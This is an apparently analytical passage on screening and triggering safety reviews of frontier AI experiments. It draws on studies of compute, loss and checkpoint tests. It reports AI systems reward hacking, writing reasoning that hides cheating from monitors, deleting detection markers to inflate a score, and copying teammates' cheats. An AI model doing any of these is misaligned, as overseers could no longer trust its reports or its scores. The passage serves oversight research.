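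The sabotage rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the cheats. But the experiment does show that a narrow flaw in scoring can lead to broader misconduct, and a new scoring procedure is more likely than an old one to contain undiscovered flaws.

Punishing a model for cheating can make the cheating harder to see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reviews two experiments that showed this. Baker and colleagues (2025) based part of the reward on the verdict of a monitor that read the model's reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that penalising only the final actions could also teach concealment, which carried over to tasks the model had not seen.

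A run can also contain a learning signal that nobody planned. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to hide its thoughts. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's follow-up evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying those models. Still, a review of the plan alone could not have caught the mistake, because the grading was not in the plan.

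The usual progress measures are not much help in predicting the outcome of a reinforcement learning run. Reward rises whether the model is solving tasks or cheating on them, and pretraining loss does not measure what reinforcement learning changes.

### Tasks that the model sets for itself

The outcomes of self-play are hard to foresee because most of the tasks are created during training. In most other reinforcement learning, people choose the tasks, so a reviewer can at least read a sample before training begins.

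In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to write programming puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, one of which is missing. To solve it, the model predicts what a program will output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or writes a program to fit several examples. The researchers supplied one starting puzzle, a program that returns its input unchanged.

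In each round, the model receives a few earlier puzzles and an instruction to write different ones. Software runs each proposed program to check that it works, gives the same output twice and avoids certain risky packages. The model then attempts the valid puzzles, the software checks its answers, and the training rewards the model both as a puzzle writer and as a solver.

The reward for writing a puzzle is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a puzzle solved in a quarter of attempts gets a reward of 0.75. This keeps pushing the puzzles towards the limit of what the model can do. It also makes the success rate during training a poor measure of progress, because the puzzles can get harder as the solver improves.

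The main experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. A 7-billion-parameter version specialised for code raised its average score on coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6. Its average in mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it was trained only on its own coding puzzles. A reviewer who tested only coding would have missed this larger change. Comparable models that other teams had trained on coding problems chosen by people gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

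A small pilot would also have been misleading. Across coding and mathematics, the gain was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The smallest model seemed to stop improving on tests close to its training tasks, while the two larger ones kept improving. The result from the 3-billion-weight model alone would have given little reason to expect more than double that gain at 14 billion.

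Some models of the same size that learned from maths problems selected by people did better in mathematics, so these results do not show that self-play can reach abilities that other training cannot. The gain also depended on the starting model. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gained only 3.2 points overall. All of these models had already learned from large amounts of human text, so part of the improvement may have come from drawing out knowledge they already had.

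Llama also produced the most worrying output. Zhao and colleagues describe an "uh-oh moment" when Llama, while composing a deliberately confusing puzzle, wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. A small model using grandiose language about a puzzle is weak evidence of any real aim. But nobody had written a task that called for the remark, and Zhao and colleagues took it as a reason for more work on safety during training.

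Later work applied the same idea to larger pieces of software. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model that plants bugs in real code and then learns to repair them. Its scores rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, two tests of software repair, and it did better than a comparison model trained on problems that people had described.

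Self-play of this kind makes a computer run large amounts of code that no person has read. *Absolute Zero* used a list of forbidden packages as one of its safeguards. That may be enough for short puzzles from a small model, but it would be weak protection against a strong coding model with network access.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

An experiment can make an AI system more capable without training a model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025), coding agents edited their own scaffold while the underlying model's weights stayed fixed. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

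The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round, it selects one or more of them as parents, and each parent writes a modified version of its own code. The new agent joins the archive only if it still works and can still edit code. Because the archive keeps many versions, not just the current best, a mediocre agent can turn out to be the ancestor of a very good one.

The successful changes were fairly ordinary, such as better tools for viewing and editing files and a procedure for producing several solutions and choosing among them. An experienced engineer could have thought of any of them but might not have predicted that together they would more than double the score. The gain was this large partly because the starting scaffold was simple, and a newer model with a well-designed scaffold may have less room to improve.

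Researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in which agents claimed to have used tools they had not used. The researchers detected the fault through markers in the agents' records. One version of the agent got a high score by removing the markers, against its instructions. An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit the system that measures it, so it should not be able to change anything used to check it.

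Newer systems leave less of the process fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates how promising an agent is from all the agents descended from it, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and that this has brought gains in more than one field.

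These differences affect what a reviewer can check before launch. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot change the rules for keeping the archive and selecting parents, so a reviewer can read those rules beforehand and know they will hold throughout the run. In Hyperagents, the modification procedure itself may change during the run. A reviewer can test Live-SWE-Agent's tools before launch, but the agent may replace them an hour later. Any earlier safety tests of the underlying model will have used a different and possibly much weaker scaffold.

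### Cheating that spreads through a group

Putting several agents together can change their behaviour even if their weights and code stay the same. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using one OpenAI model, to find out whether reward hacking spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade cheating and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

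Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced this difference to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

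Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In the first experiment, every cheating agent wrote original code rather than copying and pasting. Seeing another agent succeed may have shown them how to cheat, suggested that cheating was allowed, or both.

Rejecting a cheat only partly prevents later cheating if the cheat stays in the shared record. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

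Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds.

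Group size alone had little effect. In large teams that began with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. The cheating was also less persistent than one would expect from the headline figures. On a second problem in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% if the first problem had come with an accepted cheat and 32% if it had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

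Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with other versions in 2026. In their study, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A laboratory therefore cannot safely assume that its next model will behave in a group as its last one did.

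Vaid's experiments show that a test of one agent can give a misleading picture of how several behave. They do not show how often a real research team of agents would start cheating, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. For the thirty copies with a shared notebook, a reviewer would want to know who can write in the notebook, what the copies learn about one another's scores and whether anyone can remove a bad entry.

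### A screening list

The table turns this evidence into six questions that a team can answer from its plan. Network access is included mainly because it determines how far the harm from a surprise can spread, as the Hugging Face incident and the ROME agent's unrequested actions showed. The examples in the last column help keep the list from applying to every experiment.

| Question about the proposal | What becomes less reliable if the answer is yes | A similar case where the answer is no |
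|---|---|---|
| Does it use a reward, grader or other learning signal that the laboratory has not used before? | A rising reward, and good behaviour in conversation | New tasks with a grader that staff have already searched for loopholes |
| Will the model do more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read? | Monitoring of written reasoning, and investigation after an incident | A faster way to run the same computation |
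| Will the model create its own tasks or opponents? | Inspection of the training tasks, and forecasts from small pilots | A fixed set of machine-written tasks that staff can sample first |
| Can it reach the internet or other live systems? | The assumption that mistakes stay inside the experiment | Copies of websites on an isolated computer |
| Can it change its own code, its tools or the way it is tested? | Earlier safety tests of the same model | A choice among settings that staff wrote and tested |
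| Will many copies see or build on one another's work? | Tests of a single agent | Copies that work separately and report only to staff |

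## Triggers based on compute, loss and checkpoints

The screening questions depend on a team judging its own plan correctly, usually when it wants to start. A trigger requires less judgement because the laboratory chooses a measurable condition in advance, and someone must carry out a review or a test when a run meets it. It is difficult to find a measure that changes whenever a run becomes more dangerous. Compute, pretraining loss and test scores all do this for some experiments but barely change for others.

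### Intervals and buffers

A laboratory first chooses a quantity that tracks what its models can do and is easy to measure. The early safety policies used effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the computation, each operation counts as three. The laboratory then sets an interval, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute, and tests for dangerous abilities at each interval. If a model shows an ability that the laboratory has named as a warning sign, the laboratory stops the run until stronger precautions are in place.

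A model keeps improving between tests, so the warning sign has to appear well before the model becomes dangerous. The gap between the two, called the safety buffer, must be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose the model is tested each time its effective compute grows 4x, and the buffer is 6x. In the worst case, the model falls just short of the warning sign at one test and trains until its effective compute has quadrupled. The next test then finds the warning sign, and the model would still need 1.5x more effective compute (6 ÷ 4) to become dangerous. With an interval of 8x, the same model could reach both the warning sign and the dangerous level between two tests.

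Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, promised tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and set a safety buffer of 6x. It also promised tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. In October 2024 the company lengthened that interval to six months. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It called for an adequate safety buffer but gave no figure.

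Both companies have since dropped the fixed multiples. Anthropic now relies mainly on scheduled Risk Reports, and Google DeepMind considers whether a model is new or materially more capable than the last version it assessed. The old rules at least depended on a factual question, whether effective compute had grown fourfold since the last test. A company's claim that a new version is only slightly better is much harder to disprove.

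The arithmetic behind the old rules is still useful for setting a trigger. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(g) months to grow by a factor of k. A time limit of m months allows growth by a factor of g^(m/12). The growth rates in the table are illustrative. A rate of 9x a year could come from tripling both the amount of computation and the efficiency of the methods, and 81x from a ninefold increase in each.

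| | Growth of 9x a year | Growth of 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cross a 4x trigger | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time to cross a 6x trigger | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Growth that a three-month clock lets through | 1.7x | 3x |
| Growth that a six-month clock lets through | 3x | 9x |

A compute trigger requires more frequent tests when progress speeds up, unlike a fixed schedule. Growth of 81x a year amounts to 9x in six months, which is more than a 6x buffer can absorb, so a model tested every six months could pass one test and exceed the dangerous level before the next. At that rate, the 4x compute trigger in Anthropic's rules should have forced a test after 3.8 months. But Anthropic had added the six-month schedule to catch improvements that the compute figure might miss, and the schedule was the only protection against those.

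If the laboratory keeps training during six weeks of tests, effective compute grows by another 1.3x at the slower rate and 1.7x at the faster one. Multiplied by a 4x interval, total growth is 5.3x and 6.9x, and the second figure exceeds the buffer. The laboratory can fix this by testing faster, enlarging the buffer or requiring the run to pause until the results are in.

All of this assumes that the buffer is as large as the laboratory thinks. Staff cannot measure the distance to a dangerous model that does not exist yet, so they have to extrapolate from weaker ones. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not proved its buffer was large enough. Extrapolation is hardest for an exploratory run, which might cover the whole 6x in one step.

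### Counting computation

Laws use the raw number of operations in training, which is a simpler quantity than effective compute. The EU's threshold is 10^25 and California's is 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10^26.

Regulators have good reasons to count the operations used in a training run. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that large pretraining runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can tell which companies are running them. Regulators can also use scaling laws to roughly predict how capable the resulting model will be. A threshold based on scale therefore burdens only a few rich companies.

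Another advantage of a compute trigger inside a laboratory is that the team knows before launch how much compute a run will use. Researchers have to request chips, and the software that assigns them could hold any request above a set size until a reviewer approves it. Unlike most other triggers, this one would then work without anyone having to remember to apply it.

Caputo's main worry was that the link between scale and ability was weakening. In early 2025 he cited reports that returns from pretraining were diminishing while reasoning systems kept improving. The claim about pretraining has not held up, since pretraining advanced quickly in 2026. But thresholds based on scale have another problem, which Caputo gave less attention. Developers keep needing less compute to get the same result.

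Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. The LessWrong user backslashN says in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that an Anthropic employee confirmed that the 10^26 figure includes post-training.

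Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that the largest models, such as Mythos, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. The disclosure also doesn't show how many models exceed the EU's lower threshold. But a reviewer who looked only at runs of at least 10^26 operations would have missed most of a leading company's releases in 2026, and exploratory runs are usually much smaller.

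Adjusting for efficiency helps only if the laboratory knows how efficient the new method is, which is what the experiment is supposed to discover. Suppose the laboratory's best model took 2 × 10^25 operations, and a team wants to spend 10^25 on a new architecture. The new run uses half as many operations. If the new design is ten times as efficient, the run is equivalent to 10^26 operations on the old design, five times the old model's compute, and it crosses a 4x trigger. But if small trials had suggested only a threefold gain, the team would have estimated 1.5 times the old model's compute and gone ahead without a review.

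A trigger based on total compute can also miss a reinforcement learning run that teaches the model a lot. If a model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and a self-play run adds 5 × 10^24, the total rises by only 10%, too little to set off a trigger set at 4x. A laboratory could, and probably should, set a separate, much lower limit for reinforcement learning, but the amount of compute would still be a poor guide to what the model had learned.

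Lowering every threshold would catch more of these runs. But to allow for a tenfold gain in efficiency, a laboratory would have to cut its threshold to a tenth, which would bring in many routine trials and recreate the problem of reviewing everything.

Compute may work better as a limit on a whole company than as a test of one run. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan still thinks it may be the most important resource for AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their compute, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that companies then move compute away from research on more capable models. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Such a cap would reduce the number of risky experiments,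 but someone would still have to identify the ones that need a review.

### Pachocki's proposal for limits on loss

Pretraining loss avoids the efficiency problem because it measures what the computation achieved. To calculate it, engineers run the model on text it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each piece of text that came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Anthropic's first policy suggested calculating effective compute from results such as loss on a test set, so its 4x rule was partly a loss trigger.

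On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed making loss a shared standard. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process: training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a huge body of data. He concludes that progress in prediction is the thing to watch. To start the comparison, he published the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training.

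The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on code, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of about 37%, and the later models about 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further "transformative" abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%. A trigger based on loss therefore needs closely spaced thresholds, because a small improvement in predicting code can accompany a large gain in ability.

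Pachocki suggests that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. He gives no figure for the limit, but he expects new abilities in the window from 0.68 to 0.70. Manheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that OpenAI staff were quick to say that they were not making a specific proposal.

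The old 4x rule allowed a company to continue if its model passed tests for known dangers, whereas under Pachocki's rule it could continue only once its monitoring was good enough. A monitoring requirement suits a measure that cannot show which ability will appear next. Pachocki does not know what the next abilities will be and warns that "we may not be testing for them today". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

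Loss is also a natural choice for a limit that depends on monitoring. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss can consistently do more without writing their reasoning down, as Pachocki and colleagues had found at OpenAI. A falling loss is therefore an early sign that chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the main monitoring methods, is getting weaker.

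### How fast loss has fallen

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated the speed of progress by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the loss of 13 models, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from roughly four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

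Before the break, a model six months newer than the last would have had a loss about 0.011 lower. At the 2026 rate, the difference is 0.078, about the same as the distance from 0.76 to the bottom of Pachocki's window. A laboratory that had chosen in 2024 to test every six months and kept that schedule would be testing far too rarely. If it had instead tested each time the loss fell by 0.02, the time between tests would have shrunk automatically from about eleven months to about seven weeks.

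It isn't clear that the fast rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was most likely catching up, having failed to scale up pretraining for two years before solving the problem and applying two years of research at once. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

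Techkoll reports that two other measures, the METR Capability Index and a similar index from Epoch AI, stayed on their earlier trends. Both combine the results of many tests. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and that this can raise test scores while loss stays nearly flat. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, so the acceleration is probably partly real and partly specific to OpenAI. A trigger based on steps in loss can be used without settling this question, because it depends only on the loss the next model reaches.

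### What a loss trigger misses

Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool and is good for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it has three drawbacks when used as a limit.

The most serious problem with a loss trigger is that loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that a later reasoning model, o3, reached 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

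Anthropic built the index behind the scores and has an interest in this argument, because a crude limit on loss could restrict its own models first. But OpenAI's curve supports the argument. Mowshowitz observes that, except in the larger GPT-4.5, loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A trigger based on loss would therefore not have fired during the rise of reasoning models.

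In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens outside pretraining. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the usual rate of progress continued without any improvement in loss (the 95% range is 35% to 75%). If that carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on loss could slow them by about half at most.

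The half that loss does not measure matters most to someone reviewing experiments. It includes new rewards, self-play loops and better scaffolds.

Kaplan's next objection is that developers could raise a model's measured loss with almost no effort and without making the model weaker. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z gives every Z a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite even though it may be highly capable. Manheim thinks that most other measures would be easier to game than the loss of a pretrained model, but agrees that a company could game the loss if it set out to. Within a single laboratory, a misleading loss is more likely to be accidental than deliberate. For example, a model trained mainly on biology papers might do badly on the standard sample of code and still know a dangerous amount of biology.

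Kaplan's third concern is that a limit that stopped companies from improving pretraining would lead them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of producing models that pursue the wrong things. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, adds that a company held at a limit would keep discovering better training methods, so its next model after the limit was lifted could make a larger jump than the ones before it.

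### Comparing loss between models

Loss figures from different companies may also not be comparable. Models read text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, and companies divide text differently. Manheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to guess, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed loss limit than they are.

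Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one model's tokenizer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, and the second model appears to be almost inside Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by something that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters, corrects for this. OpenAI staff told Manheim's side of the debate that the adjustment is not hard. But a laboratory has to remember to make it, because an exploratory architecture may well come with a new tokenizer. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

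Companies also test on different text. The Rupture Brief notes that every laboratory uses its own private code, so outsiders cannot compare or check the results. A shared test would solve this problem only while its text stayed out of everyone's training data. Ivanov's results are mildly reassuring about the choice of text, since his main finding hardly changed whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other material.

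Small differences in loss can mislead even when two models use the same tokenizer and the same test. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, a cautious model that assigns 60% probability to every right answer gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.51. A bolder model that assigns 99% to the right answer on nine questions and 1% on the tenth gets only nine right, but its average loss is 0.47. A loss trigger should therefore include a margin, so that a run just on the safe side of it does not count as clearly safe.

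### What Kaplan would measure as well

Besides loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measurements of how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its compute.

These measures would have caught o3, and a measure of evasion comes closer to the danger than any figure for loss. However, nobody can measure a finished model's abilities before the run ends. Kaplan thinks the measures would fit well with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait for a time before using a new frontier model to develop stronger ones. That is sensible as a check before internal use, but by then the run is over. A laboratory can, however, know before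 a run what share of its research AI does. This share describes the whole company, so it might justify stricter triggers for every team, but it would not show which team's experiment to examine.

### Testing at checkpoints

The decision to launch a run depends on what people expect the model to do. Testing checkpoints lets a laboratory measure some of the model's abilities while it can still stop the run.

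A test at a checkpoint can catch a skill that nobody was training. In *Absolute Zero*, a model that practised only on coding puzzles improved most in mathematics, which no reviewer could have learned from the puzzles' design. A test can also catch bad behaviour that begins partway through training. In Anthropic's reward hacking experiments, models started to misbehave more widely around the time they learned to cheat, so a test soon afterwards could have found the problem long before training ended. Engineers can also use checkpoints to compare the run with its plan. Someone checking what the reward was actually based on might have noticed that OpenAI was accidentally grading written reasoning.

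Loss may be the most useful early check for a new architecture. Before launch, the team writes down the loss it expects at several points in the run, based on its small trials. If the loss a tenth of the way through is much lower than expected, the design is more efficient than the team thought. The team can then recalculate the effective compute of the full run and decide whether it needs a review while most of the run is still to come.

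Compute, loss and reward are poor measures of what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so labs need another way to decide when to test it. A lab could run a short set of automatic tests at every saved checkpoint, using tasks outside the training set. If any score had risen by more than a fixed amount since the last thorough assessment, the lab would pause the run until it had completed another thorough assessment. The lighter tests that the EU Code requires could serve this purpose, since companies choose their own trigger points for them.

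The laboratory should decide in advance what it will do about a bad result. Otherwise, a team that has already spent most of its budget will explain away a worrying score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says safety frameworks set out how and when companies test for dangerous abilities and how the results affect development decisions.

Checkpoint tests often make a model look weaker than it is. A base model halfway through pretraining may not follow instructions, so testers have to give it some extra training and a decent scaffold to get a meaningful score. In many pretraining runs, engineers also make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end, and performance improves noticeably as they do. A checkpoint from before that stage will understate the finished model's performance even if nothing unusual happens, which is another reason for a buffer.

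The tests are also getting less dependable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained. A test also covers only the situations it imitates, as Anthropic found with its audits of Mythos Preview.

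A checkpoint test can't undo what happened before it. An agent with internet access can break into a website in the first hour of a run, and a dangerous model's weights can be stolen as soon as they are saved. Developers therefore have to decide on network access and security before launch.

### Which experiments slip through

The table applies these triggers to a small model with a new architecture, a self-play run on an existing frontier model, and thirty copies of a model sharing a notebook for a week.

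| Trigger | New architecture | Self-play | Thirty copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computation | Misses a small run, however efficient the design | Misses it, because the run adds little to the model's total | Misses it, because there is no training |
| Effective compute | Catches it before launch only if the team already knows how efficient the design is | Misses it unless the measure includes gains from post-training | Misses it |
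| Pretraining loss | Catches an unusually good model during the run, if the test text suits it | Misses it, because loss hardly changes | Misses it |
| A fixed date | Catches it only if the date falls at a useful time | The same | The same |
| Checkpoint tests | Catch abilities that the tests cover | Catch abilities that the tests cover | Do not apply, because the weights never change |

The notebook experiment avoids nearly every trigger, although it could involve the most capable model. A laboratory could still base a trigger on agent-hours, which the team knows before the experiment starts. Thirty copies working around the clock for a week amount to 5,040 agent-hours (30 × 24 × 7). The laboratory could, for example, require a review above 1,000 unsupervised agent-hours, and lower the limit for agents that can reach the internet or edit their own code. That threshold is arbitrary, and it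 would need to fall as models improve, because one strong agent may be more dangerous than thirty weak ones.

Staff could also create something like checkpoints by pausing the copies every twelve hours, saving the notebook and any code the copies have written, and testing the group as a whole before letting it continue. Testing one copy alone would not be enough, given how cheating spread in Vaid's experiments.

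## Forecasting a run's capabilities before it starts

A capability forecast predicts what a finished model will be able to do. A team can make one before training starts, whereas checkpoint tests need a partly trained model. OpenAI's framework already relies on such forecasts when it calls for extra safeguards during development. Laboratories can predict pretraining loss well when they scale up a familiar method. They are worse at predicting particular abilities, especially for a new method, so a reviewer needs to know both what a forecast predicts and how wrong it could be.

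### From small models to a predicted score

Engineers train several small models the same way they plan to train the large one. They fit a curve relating the small models' losses to their compute and extend it to the planned run's compute. Then they convert the predicted loss into a task score, using models whose loss and score they already know.

Researchers call the curve a scaling law. Its most common form, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is:

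L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | Pretraining loss |
| N | Number of weights in the model |
| D | Amount of training data, in tokens |
| E | The loss that remains however large the model and the data become, because text is partly unpredictable |
| A and α | Constants that set how fast the loss falls as the model grows |
| B and β | Constants that set how fast the loss falls as the data grows |

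Training takes a total of C ≈ 6ND operations. If a laboratory chooses the best balance of N and D for each C, the part of the loss above E shrinks as a power of C. The law then simplifies to L = aC^b + c, where b is negative and c is the same floor as E.

Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computation and reach losses of 1.50, 1.30 and 1.14. The second improvement (0.16) is four-fifths of the first (0.20). If each further tenfold increase in computation brings four-fifths of the previous improvement, the curve levels off at a floor of 0.50, and the forecast loss at 10,000 units is 0.91. But if the third run had reached 1.15, a difference of only 0.01, the floor would move to 0.70 and the forecast would rise by 0.04 to 0.95. Lourie and colleagues saw the same problem in real models, where curves fitted to independent sets of small runs agreed near the data but gave wildly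 different estimates of the floor.

Converting loss into a score adds another source of error. In the best case, according to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), the score y follows a curve such as y = p + q × e^(rL), where L is the loss. Engineers fit the constants p, q and r separately for each task.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two successful forecasts. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, and without using any of its results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code. It based this prediction on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Before training ended, OpenAI also registered predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth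 of its computation.

For HumanEval, OpenAI fitted a curve to the average logarithm of the pass rate. This works only if the small models sometimes succeed, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and any others that some model in the comparison had failed to solve even once in many attempts. It sorted the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty and published the curve for the third easiest group. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

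The forecasts covered skills that much weaker models already had to some degree, and OpenAI had trained all the models with the same methods. A reviewer of an exploratory run often has neither advantage.

Later work suggests that extrapolating so far is not always reliable. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this by backtesting, or predicting the result of a run that has already finished, using the openly available model Pythia-12B as the target. On the benchmark tested, forecasts were useful when they drew on models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. If that limit applied to a planned run of 10^25 operations, the laboratory would need a pilot run of about 10^23 operations, which is itself a substantial experiment.

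### Scores that follow no trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho also checked how often task scores follow a smooth trend. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement in 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models got better, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

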